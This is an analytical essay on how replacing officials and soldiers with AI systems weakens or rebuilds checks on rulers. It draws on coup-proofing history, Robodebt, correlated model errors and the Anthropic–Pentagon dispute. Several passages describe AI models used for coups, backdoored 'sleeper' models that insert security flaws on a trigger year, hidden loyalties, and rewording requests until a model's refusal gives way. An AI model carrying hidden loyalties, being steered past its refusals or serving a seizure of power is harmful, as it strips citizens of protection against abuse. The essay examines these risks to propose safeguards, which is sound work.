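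In *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016), Sheena Chestnut Greitens compared authoritarian governments in Taiwan, the Philippines and South Korea. Rulers who feared coups tended to split their security agencies and recruit from a narrow group. Those agencies competed with one another and knew less about the people they policed, so they were worse at singling out opponents, and they used more violence. De Bruin told The New Republic that human rights violations are much more common in conflicts involving paramilitary units, although governments may send such units to conflicts that are already the most violent.

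In February 1982, two years before they faced each other, the Defence Companies and the Special Forces both helped put down an Islamist uprising in the Syrian city of Hama, where government troops killed thousands of people, many of them civilians. The two forces acted independently when Assad's brother threatened him, but not when the government ordered them to attack a rebellious city. Both had Alawite commanders who owed their positions to Assad and had reason to fear an Islamist victory. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, the covariance between the two forces' failures depended on the kind of abuse, and was highest for the kind that did most harm to ordinary Syrians.

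A president may also turn to a separate force when the army is unwilling. Elected governments have rarely created new ones. *Only 4 democracies have created paramilitary police squads since 1960* (De Bruin 2026) includes the United States among the four, assuming that ICE qualifies. ICE was not designed to prevent coups, but its armed officers are outside the military chain of command, so they could still carry out an order that generals had refused.

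A ruler may not dare to send a favoured guard away from the capital. Powell (2017) argues in *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict* that coup-proofing contributes most to rebellion when the risk of a coup is high, because rulers then hesitate to deploy the units that protect them. During the Gulf War, for example, Saddam appears to have kept one division of the Republican Guard in or near Baghdad throughout the ground fighting.

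A ruler is also limited by the size of the group he trusts. Quinlivan calculates that a community needs more than 70,000 members to supply 10,000 men aged 20 to 39, even if every man of that age serves. Alawites made up about 12 percent of Syrians, so if all their men in that age range had joined the security forces, they would have supplied fewer than 14 personnel for every 1,000 inhabitants. Northern Ireland had about 20 per 1,000 during its conflict. Saddam's own tribe was only about 0.1 percent of Iraq's population. When he expanded the Republican Guard to 28 brigades during the war with Iran, he had to recruit from many other communities and enlist college students. A ruler who needs a large force must therefore usually accept soldiers with other loyalties, unless machines can do the soldiers' work.

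## Which sources of independence AI substitution removes and which it preserves

A ruler with armed machines could do without soldiers who have other loyalties, and AI systems could replace such people in tax offices, courts and newsrooms too. How much independence these checks on power would lose depends on how much of each person's work the systems take over.

An AI system could do some or all of the work of an official who decides whether a family keeps its housing benefit. It might advise her by finding the relevant rules and summarising the file, while she still weighs the case and writes the decision. It might draft the decision for her to sign. Or it might replace her, so that the decision goes out without anyone having read it. Drafting is the hardest to assess, because she keeps the legal responsibility but may hardly look at the case. If she signs 200 drafts in an eight-hour day,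 she has less than two and a half minutes for each.

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares AI drafting to the work of ministers and courtiers in imperial China. Under the Tang dynasty, palace eunuchs who began as messengers came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. The emperor kept the right to decide everything, but the eunuchs largely determined which matters he considered. Niu also compares countries from 2016 to 2024 and finds fewer publicly recorded AI failures where the state was more capable and more digital. These states may be hiding their failures inside the administration, as Niu suspects, or they may have fewer failures.

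### How much government work AI does in 2026

The United States publishes an inventory of its civilian agencies' AI uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, which classed 445 of them as high-impact, including 215 at Veterans Affairs. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* reports that about half of the 3,611 were in operation or on trial, and counts 114 high-impact uses at the Justice Department and 55 at Homeland Security. The inventory leaves out the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies' national security work, where an abuse could do the most damage.

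Nobody knows exactly how fast government AI use is growing. Government Executive puts the 2025 increase over 2024 at 105 percent, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts it at nearly 70 percent. Some of the growth reflects broader reporting rather than new use. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began to report research projects.

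Most of this is advice and drafting. More than three quarters of the largest agencies have each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. A State Department official estimates that its chatbot saves each user about two hours a week. Some state governments have gone further. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) describes them using AI to process unemployment claims, court cases and permits.

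Staff cuts may lead agencies that use AI to draft work for staff to use it to replace them. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, Will (2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programmes at the Agriculture Department, told a meeting that the department no longer has enough people to supervise every AI task. He would let AI agents work alone only with narrow permissions and constant monitoring. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection told the same meeting that he wanted to keep humans involved.

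The inventory probably understates how often AI effectively makes the decision. A use counts as high-impact only if the AI output is the "principal basis" for a decision. FedScoop reports that agencies presumed another 110 uses were high-impact but then decided they were not, in many cases because of this test. An official who has two and a half minutes per draft still formally makes the decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to say what the principal basis is when a person acts on a machine's output.

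### Why AI staff might resist less than people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the consent theory of power to AI. States have needed their people as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. That need gave rulers a reason to educate them and grant them rights, and it gave officials and soldiers the chance to refuse orders. If AI systems produce most of the wealth and do most of the state's work, a government loses less by neglecting its citizens, as some oil-rich governments already do. Kulveit and colleagues also expect rulers to like AI officials because systems they can control will not take bribes, build up power of their own or defy an order out of conviction. This can happen without anyone plotting it, as long as each ministry prefers cheaper and more predictable staff.

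*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research group Forethought, is about deliberate plots to seize power. Even a dictator needs thousands of helpers, but a workforce of AI systems could be loyal to one person. Forethought accepts that this would not happen by default, because the public and the other branches of government would press for systems that obey the law. But it expects leaders to push for systems loyal to themselves, and a war or other crisis to cut scrutiny short. In one of its scenarios, an army buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict.

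Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, thinks a president could gain much of this control lawfully and with existing technology. He argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) that the main limit on presidents has been practical, because nearly three million employees can stall, misread an instruction or never hear of it. A model trained on a president's speeches and orders could check every memo against what the president would probably want, even on subjects the president has never considered. Agencies already do something simpler. FedScoop reports that part of the health department uses AI to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with President Trump's orders against diversity programmes.

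O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, points out that AI systems would not fear prosecution, worry about their reputations after leaving government or suffer a crisis of conscience. One AI system might eventually do the work of a whole department, so it could do more harm than one wicked official. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, add that governments will build their systems to keep secrets, so officials may give them the most questionable work. The systems may also finish it before a court can intervene.

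These are predictions, and none rests on a case in which AI staff helped a ruler carry out an abuse. They also leave out a benefit of replacing people who can be afraid or ambitious, which is that a ruler can use the same threat or bribe on many of them. Montesinos could not have bought an AI judge with $5,000 a month, and a vacancy on the Supreme Court would not make one more favourable to the president. AI substitution would remove several common causes of failure along with the old sources of independence, but it would add a new common cause, control of the model's training and instructions.

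### A thousand officials or a thousand copies

Suppose an abuse involves 1,000 officials, each of whom refuses to take part with probability 0.05. If they decide independently, the chance that none refuses is 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 in 10²³. Suppose the government then replaces them with 1,000 copies of one AI model. Each copy refuses with probability 0.9, but all the copies make the same choice, so the chance that none refuses is 0.1.

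When one refusal is enough to stop the abuse, the thousand copies protect about as well as 45 of the officials, since the chance that all 45 comply, 0.95⁴⁵, is also about 0.1. But as the number of refusals needed rises, the copies soon do better.

| Refusals needed to stop the abuse | Chance with 1,000 officials | Chance with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Practically certain | 90% |
| 50 | 52% | 90% |
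| 300 | Practically none | 90% |

The officials are more likely than the copies to produce enough refusals when a check needs 41 or fewer. On average only 50 officials refuse, so a check that needs 300 refusals will almost never get them from officials who decide independently. The copies all make the same choice, so either all of them refuse or none do.

The officials' advantage in the first row also depends on their deciding independently, which real officials do not do. If all 1,000 comply on one occasion in ten, such as during a war, the chance that none refuses is at least 0.1, and the copies are no worse. The example therefore supports keeping people only to the extent that something keeps their failures independent.

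Copies of a model do not always answer alike, since their files and instructions differ and most models choose their words partly at random. This variation is a weaker check than it seems, because a manager can give a refused task to another copy. A clerk who refuses remembers the request and may tell someone, but nobody else learns of a copy's refusal unless someone reads the logs. The manager can also reword the request in private. If each new wording had an independent 10 percent chance of getting past the model, at least one of seven would succeed more often than not. Forethought warns that military leaders could use AI to help write justifications that persuade other AI systems to support a coup.

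The 0.9 is also less stable than the 0.05 because it comes from the model's specification. Whoever can rewrite the specification can reduce it to zero for every copy at once, whereas no ruler could change the consciences of a thousand people that way.

### What becomes of each source

Replacing human staff with AI removes, by default, the sources of independence that depended on who did the work. Sources that depend on how a country divides power between institutions remain, at least in law.

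| Source of independence | If AI drafts and an official signs | If AI replaces the official |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of prosecution | Remains, but the signer may not know what she is signing | Remains only for those who buy, instruct or run the system |
| Career | Remains | Goes, along with the ruler's power to reward |
| Varied conscience | Remains, but depends on what the draft reveals | One set of limits for each model |
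| Leaks | Fewer people read the original files | Only a few technicians and managers know |
| Local ties | Remain | Go, except among elected local leaders |
| Number of people needed | Falls as each official handles more cases | Falls to almost none |
| Separate recruitment | Remains, unless one model screens the applicants | Becomes procurement |
| Professional duty | Remains, but drafts may carry another body's assumptions | Becomes specification |
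| Separate legal powers and appointment of heads | Remain | Remain, but the heads may all rely on one model |
| Competing media owners | Remain | Remain, but their outlets may share a model |
| Human juries | Remain | Remain where the law requires people |
| Divided security forces | Remain | Remain if their machines do not share software or a controller |

Punishment works on people because they value their freedom, time and rank. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue that a bureaucracy depends on its members responding to penalties in this way, so responsibility has to stay with identifiable people. The few people who buy and manage the AI systems can still go to prison, but a president can choose those few for loyalty and promise them pardons. Schmitz and Bryson also draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka,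 who found value in officials in one office having different moral outlooks, because some will question an instruction that others accept. They think counting AI copies as staff understates the loss of these differences. By the formula for effective sample size, a thousand copies that always agree count as one.

AI substitution leaves fewer insiders who could leak, but those who remain may see more. A technician with access to an AI system's logs would be in much the same position as Edward Snowden, and could copy records of work that thousands of clerks used to do. This requires the logs to exist, and Schmitz and Bryson note that digital systems keep complete, searchable records only if someone designs them to. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that the US National Archives told agencies in August that using AI for "personal convenience"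 does not fall under the rules on keeping records. This exemption is sensible for reminders or spelling checks, but if officials apply it more broadly, the remaining insiders will have fewer documents to leak.

Replacing soldiers with armed drones removes the restraint that comes from having relatives in the crowd. Governors and sheriffs who owe nothing to the president will remain independent, but their refusal to help is effective mainly because Washington lacks the staff to do the work itself. If machines can do a sheriff's part of an immigration raid, the anti-commandeering rule will still protect his right to refuse, but his refusal will lose most of its effect. Strikes lose force in the same way. Reagan could replace the air traffic controllers, but he could not have found enough substitutes for every trade at once.

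*Structure.* If a model drafts a court's judgments, the court will keep its power to void a decree, and the president will not gain the power to dismiss the judges. But if the court, the ministry that wrote the decree and the newspaper that covers it all use one model, and that model wrongly treats the decree as routine, all three may miss the problem despite having different heads, budgets and owners. A ruler who would have had to pay seven newspaper owners for their silence might instead make one arrangement with the supplier of the model that all seven use to sift documents. Jurors are harder to get around, since prosecutors still need twelve human votes for an indictment. But a government can choose penalties that need no jury, such as cancelling a licence or a benefit, and AI lets it impose these cheaply in large numbers.

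### Hiring becomes buying, and duty becomes a document

A government makes 1,000 decisions when it hires 1,000 officials, usually through many managers over many years, but it may make only one when it buys an AI system. O'Keefe argues that if a few systems do nearly all of a department's work, their design matters at least as much as the choice of the department's head, whom the Senate must confirm.

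Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Government Executive reports that the Trump administration then ordered agencies to stop using the company's software, which appeared 25 times in the inventory. Because Anthropic's terms applied to every copy of its models, its refusal was like a refusal by an entire profession, and the order was like dismissing that profession. No president could dismiss every lawyer or doctor in the government and have replacements at work within months. The courts' separation from the executive still provided a check. In March 2026 a federal judge, Rita Lin, granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in its dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk.

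Hiring can also lose some of its independence. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the government's personnel office advised in August that AI tools for evaluating applicants probably do not need the stricter risk controls. If every agency screened applicants with the same model, that model would help select staff for all of them, even though each agency still hired its own people. Rozenshtein writes that in early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, which was cutting the federal workforce, used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort existing federal employees' replies to an email offering them the chance to resign. He warns that similar tools could search staff messages for disloyalty, which would make the remaining humans less willing to object.

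An AI model gets its standards of professional duty from its specification and training rather than from years in one profession. A supplier could give the court's and the army's copies of a model different written duties. Both copies would still have the same training, so an argument that misled one would be likely to mislead the other.

A specification is also much easier to change than a profession. Chile's courts kept deferring to the executive for fifteen years after democracy returned, and a better specification might have corrected that in a day. But that speed helps whoever controls the specification, who could undo a century of judicial independence just as quickly.

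### Did automation remove resistance to Robodebt?

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good test because people designed it and a computer then did much of the work. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*, an account of its inquiry into officials' conduct. The aim was to recover welfare overpayments from people who had under-reported their earnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how it worked:

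1. The system took a person's income for the year from tax records.
2. It spread that income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights.
3. It compared each average with what the person had reported for that fortnight.
4. If the average was higher, it asked the person to prove that the report was right.
5. If the person could not, the department demanded money back.

Suppose a woman earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job, went on benefits and correctly reported earning nothing. Her tax record showed $13,000 for the year, an average of $500 a fortnight, so the system inferred that she had hidden $500 in every fortnight on benefits. Australian law required the department to assess what she actually earned each fortnight. The New Daily (2023) reports that the scheme wrongly took more than $750 million from 381,000 people.

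Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, lists objections that officials raised before the robodebt scheme began. In November 2014 David Mason, of the Department of Social Services, wrote that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. In January 2015 his colleague Murray Kimber said the plan would need a change in the law, and Andrew Whitecross told the Department of Human Services, which wanted to run the scheme, that Social Services did not support it. Ministers still approved it in March. The anti-corruption commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officers at Social Services while the two departments prepared the proposal for the cabinet.

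So automation cannot explain the first failure. People saw the problem and said so, and other people bypassed them. The scheme also had a stage in which staff handled the cases manually. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, complained in early 2016 that she and her colleagues were "being asked to commit a fraudulent act". A year later she wrote to the head of her department. Neither warning changed the policy, and she retired in July 2017.

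Automation made the scheme enormous. Information Age reports that the department wanted to raise as many debts in a week as it usually raised in a year, which would have taken about fifty times the staff to do by hand at the old pace. By late 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers. Fifty times as many officers would have included more people like Taylor, and many of them would have found payslips that disproved the debt. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme as concluding that automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". That finding is about harm, and it does not show that more officers would have stopped the policy, even though they would have caught more mistakes.

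The outside checks did little better at first. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, decided in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law. The anti-corruption commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services who had herself once raised concerns about averaging, intentionally misled that investigation. It cleared the four other people referred to it and decided it lacked the admissible evidence to seek prosecutions. Deception only partly explains the Ombudsman's decision. Ombudsman staff still had doubts, and according to The New Daily (2023), the final report omitted questions about legality that were in their draft. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled against averaging in individual cases, but the department did not appeal, so the rulings stayed unpublished and the scheme continued.

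Legal action ended the scheme. Benefit recipients sued, and in March 2019 the government's solicitors warned that one case did "not appear to be hopeless". The Solicitor-General advised in September that averaged tax data alone could not prove a debt, and the government conceded a case in the Federal Court in November. These checks were structural, and automation had left them intact, but they took more than four years to stop the scheme. The Royal Commission came only after a change of government in 2022.

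Robodebt involved no AI in the modern sense. The computer only divided by 26 and compared two numbers. A current language model given the legislation might well have detected the flaw that Mason noticed, and flagged it in all 20,000 cases a week. But it is unclear whether anyone would have seen those flags or left the model switched on.

### The case for more obedient staff

AI could follow the law more reliably than people do. Most officials at Józefów and in Chile's courts complied, so a model that refused nine in ten unlawful orders would do much better than they did. Schmitz and Bryson think well-designed AI could make a bureaucracy more transparent and even more legitimate, provided people remain answerable for it and can check that it works.

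However, rulers rarely give plainly unlawful orders. O'Keefe expects capable systems to be good at finding loopholes, which are legal by definition. Forethought asks what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis, when two authorities disagree about the law. A thousand officials would divide, and some would wait or ask for advice, but copies of one model would probably all take the same side. Courts have also approved some of the worst abuses. Many officers in the war-college survey said they would probably resign over the internment of citizens even if the Supreme Court had ruled it lawful, whereas a model that followed only the law would carry it out.

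Obedience also has a democratic defence, since voters elect the president but not the official who stalls the president's housing policy. Rozenshtein uses the Supreme Court's terms to argue that if the president has a special right to direct the executive because the whole nation elects him, a system that applies his preferences to millions of decisions looks like the height of accountability. Rozenshtein rejects this defence and thinks that bureaucratic friction may be what protects Americans from tyranny. O'Keefe and colleagues are more sympathetic, and say that a president with more power to carry out a policy agenda is not inherently a problem.

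The democratic defence is convincing for ordinary policy. Officials who delay a lawful programme because they dislike it are frustrating the voters, and AI would remove some delay of this kind. But voters also elect the legislature, whose laws the president has to carry out, and a president's mandate lasts only while the next election is fair. Staff who will do anything a president asks would also make that election unfair by removing opponents from the voter rolls if asked.

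The strongest evidence against keeping human staff is their own record. The Australian Public Service Commission found that almost all the officials investigated over Robodebt had failed to challenge the status quo as concerns emerged. SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds* reports that twelve of them broke the code of conduct 97 times. If people comply this readily, replacing them with AI may seem to remove little independence.

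Even these officials made the scheme harder to run and easier to expose. Mason, Kimber and Taylor put their objections in writing, and the Royal Commission could use them years later. Withnell misled another department, and Wilson misled the Ombudsman, because people there might otherwise have objected. If one AI model had drafted the proposal, the other department's comments and the Ombudsman's review, the same mistake could have passed through all three without anyone having to mislead anyone.

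## Rebuilding independence with separate AI models and human sign-off

If two departments and an ombudsman's office all use the same model, one mistake can pass through all three. An obvious remedy is to give each a model from a different company. A government could do this quickly, since several companies sell models good enough for the work. The benefit depends on how often those models make the same mistakes.

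### How often different models are wrong together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third by chance. Among 349 openly available models on a test with up to ten options per question, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company tended to agree more, but accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies. If that pattern holds, models' errors will become more alike as the models improve.

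Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which twenty employers each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants received no interview, compared with about 0.3 percent if the rankings had been unrelated. Some were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible employer would reject, so shared errors explain only part of the gap. But a prisoner who petitions twenty courts, each with its own AI assistant, may have far fewer than twenty separate chances.

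In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. The three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones by the formula for effective sample size. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

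Spiro's method probably exaggerates how alike the models are. It defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. All the models are scored against the same outcome, so a surprising one pushes their errors in the same direction. If half the events happen, two forecasters who know nothing about them and choose probabilities independently, with an average of 50 percent and a standard deviation of 20 points, will have errors with a correlation of 0.86. The comparison with people is therefore informative only if the human figures come from the same calculation on similar questions.

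A related objection applies to Kim's results. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same kind of test data but allowed for some questions being harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee had done for software. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. But researchers have to infer a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong, so if every model has the same flaw, the questions it affects look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models' errors seemed unrelated. The correlation appeared only after they added other companies' models.

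Two models may both miss an unlawful order to take a family's home, either because they share a flaw or because the order is hard to recognise as unlawful. The harm to the family is the same, but the government needs to know the reason to choose a remedy. Another vendor's model may lack the flaw, but if the case is hard for every model, the government needs a check that tends to fail on different cases, such as a caseworker who has met the family.

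A second model can still be worth having. If two models each miss 10 percent of unlawful orders and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5 percent of those orders will get past both. That is much worse than the 1 percent for independent models, but little more than half the rate for one model alone.

Training one model several times would be cheaper than buying from rivals. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, work out when this helps. Training involves some randomness, so a new run on the same data may avoid an error caused by chance. But if the error comes from a gap in the data, each new run is likely to repeat it, and only more independent data will help. For example, if a type of abuse appears on average once in 10,000 cases, a training set of 10,000 cases has a 37 percent chance of containing no example of it. If the set contains none, ten models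 trained on it would all lack the example. Three independently collected sets of that size would all lack it only 5 percent of the time. But as Spiro notes, all the major companies train on large portions of the public internet, so their data is far from independent.

Vendors' models differ in how they interpret government documents. In *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same checklist for analysing 91 AI policies, then tested the results on 883 more documents. Grok typically put more than 70 percent of its weight on a single aim, while ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely to identify several. In a Biden-era rule on exporting AI technology, ChatGPT and Claude picked out audit and cybersecurity requirements that Grok missed. Carvão and colleagues warn that a software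 update could narrow or widen these differences. ChatGPT and Claude gave similar readings, so an agency that bought all three models might get closer to two distinct interpretations than three.

There is some evidence that models newer than those Kim and Spiro tested also differ in political slant. Frazier and Reddie (2026), in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, cite a *Washington Post* test of answers to policy questions. ChatGPT-5.5 gave left-leaning answers in the vast majority of cases, while most answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 were neutral. Models with different politics could still overlook the same unlawful order. A government could measure this directly by planting fictitious unlawful orders among ordinary files and counting how many get past every model it is considering.

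### A separate specification for each institution

Even very different models will fail together if their instructions all require them to do whatever the president wants. Giving each institution's model its own specification would restore some of the differences between professional duties. The table shows one possible arrangement.

| Institution | Its model follows | Its model refuses to | Who writes the specification | Who tests the model |
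|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Statutes and precedent | Take instructions from the government or any other party | A council of judges | Technical staff whom the courts employ |
| Legislature | The lawful instructions of the member using it | Disclose that member's work to rivals or the executive | A committee with equal numbers from each side | Separate experts for each side |
| Agency | The statutes that give the agency its powers | Act without legal authority, even on a minister's order | The agency, after public consultation | An auditor who answers to the legislature |

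The agency's model would be a law-following AI, one that refuses to act illegally even when its user orders it to. O'Keefe has argued that governments should require this, but no longer thinks it is enough, because a government system would also need something like good character to handle cases the law doesn't cover. Congress could hardly define good character in a statute, but O'Keefe thinks it could assess the character of a particular system, much as senators assess a nominee's character from past conduct.

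Someone also has to decide what the law requires. If an agency's model accepts the opinions of the president's lawyers, the president can change the model's duties with a memo. If it accepts only court rulings, it will probably fail whenever the courts do, like an officer who carries out detentions because a judge has approved them. The second arrangement is better because the president would have to win over the judges first, but the model would still be far from independent of the courts.

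Courts have particular reason to want control over their own AI systems. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) reports a survey of 112 federal judges, more than 60 percent of whom had used at least one AI tool in their work. They were more likely to use AI inside legal research products than general chatbots. Ho and Martin propose that the judiciary run its own secure service, where judges and their staff could compare several companies' models. They would also limit vendors' ability to recognise judicial users, because a vendor might show judges a different version from the one it sells to everyone else. Uber once did something similar when it showed regulators cars in its app that didn't exist. South Korea's Supreme Court is going further by developing its own model for sentencing, at a cost of more than $7 million. A court that owns its model depends less on vendors,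 but the model may be weaker.

Frazier and Reddie want the public to help choose government models. For each area of work, such as policing or immigration, a randomly chosen panel would consider hypothetical cases, and the government would favour the model whose conclusions and reasons came closest to the panel's. The cases would stay secret until the test so that companies could not train their models for them. Random selection would make the panels hard for a ruler to capture. But Frazier and Reddie admit that the process could make policy too uniform, and that a model could score well by copying the public's mistakes. The worry about copying mistakes is greatest for courts, which often have to protect people whom the majority dislikes.

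A specification is also only as useful as the test of whether a model follows it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* discusses models trained to covertly advance the interests of one person or group. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove this behaviour failed. In another, auditors looked for a goal that researchers had hidden in a model. Those who had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and training data found it, while a team that could only question the model did not.

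In the United States, the bodies best placed to look for secret loyalties are part of the executive branch. Officials there would want to find a loyalty to a foreign government or to the model's developer, but not necessarily one to the president. They also have a lot of influence over developers through defence contracts, export licences for chips and antitrust cases. The foundation doesn't claim that any administration has planted such a loyalty. It proposes an evaluator within the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, or in a similarly insulated new body.

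By this argument, the commission that would run Frazier and Reddie's panels should not be in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as they propose, because the center is part of the Commerce Department. An evaluator that answers to Congress would be more independent of the president, but perhaps not by much when one party controls both branches. The evaluator should therefore include experts chosen by each party, with equal access to the weights and training data.

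### When a company refuses: Anthropic and the Pentagon

A specification protects the public only while the company that makes the model upholds its restrictions. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026 shows what can happen when a company does. US defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, under contracts that barred its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

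The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes a meeting on 24 February. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from defence work, or use an emergency production law to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk under two different laws.

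The government's case rests partly on democratic accountability. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argued that a company may decline the government's business but should not become embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations". The Pentagon also worried about reliability, because Anthropic retrains Claude for each new version and officials feared it might change the model's behaviour to block work they considered lawful. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made officials doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding.

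Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated surveillance by AI. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Its restrictions existed only in the contract, because it could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model. In Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer Kelly Dunbar argues that a government that distrusts a model can stop buying it without labelling the company a threat to national security.

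The courts have reached different results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and set aside the designation under one of the laws. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the designation under the other, broader law. The majority held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation. It also held that the broader law covers a company that alters its product to prevent some uses, however good its motives. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress meant to stop sabotage, not the open enforcement of restrictions in a contract.

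A federal court ruling in Washington lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

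A company's refusal is a new kind of check on power. It is strong in some ways, because the company understands the model's weaknesses better than the government does and one decision covers every copy of the model. But the check fails if any capable rival agrees to the government's terms. The Pentagon signed agreements with four leading AI companies in 2025. If each had an independent 70 percent chance of refusing a demand, all four would refuse only 24 percent of the time. Punishing the first company to refuse also gives the others the same reason to comply. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to choose between agreeing to Hegseth's demands and risking the same label.

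Nobody elected Anthropic's managers, and a company could use the same power to obstruct a policy that voters support. Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, find it worrying that a company's resolve, rather than the law, stood in the way of autonomous weapons. They therefore agree with AFPI that vendors should not set the limits, but they want Congress to set them, with an independent civil service to warn it of new dangers. They also want the government to build more of its own AI. That would end its dependence on vendors but also vendors' ability to refuse, so the civil servants who built the models would need strong protection.

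### What a human signature is worth

Human sign-off means that an AI system's decision takes effect only after a named person approves it. This would put someone with a conscience and something to lose back into the process. But people tend to approve what a computer recommends. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied this with a simulated flight task in "Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?" (1999). People with a usually reliable computer aid sometimes followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. They were also more likely than people without the aid to miss problems it had not flagged.

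Legal training doesn't prevent such mistakes. Ho and Martin report that two federal judges acknowledged their staff had used AI to draft orders containing false material. One order attributed invented quotations to the defendants.

Reviewers may also share some of the model's biases. Spiro compared the models' errors with those of people on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, people tended to go wrong on the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. On later questions the resemblance disappeared. Spiro infers that the models learned existing human biases from their training data, though five topics are too few to prove it. Spiro also followed 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared and found no clear sign that people's forecasts had moved towards the models' answers, beyond a general movement towards the truth. But the study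 had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured, and an overworked official might be much easier to influence than these unusually skilled forecasters.

A reviewer needs information that did not come only from the model. Ho and Martin had an AI agent study how a federal agency had handled public objections to a change in its rules. The agency had received 88,800 comments, and the agent took 18 minutes to search them and write a memo with quotations and citations. Ho and Martin inspected the agent's steps and found that it had retrieved only the top ten results of each search. A judge who saw only the polished memo could not have known what was missing. Reviewers need the original file and a record of what the model searched and left out.

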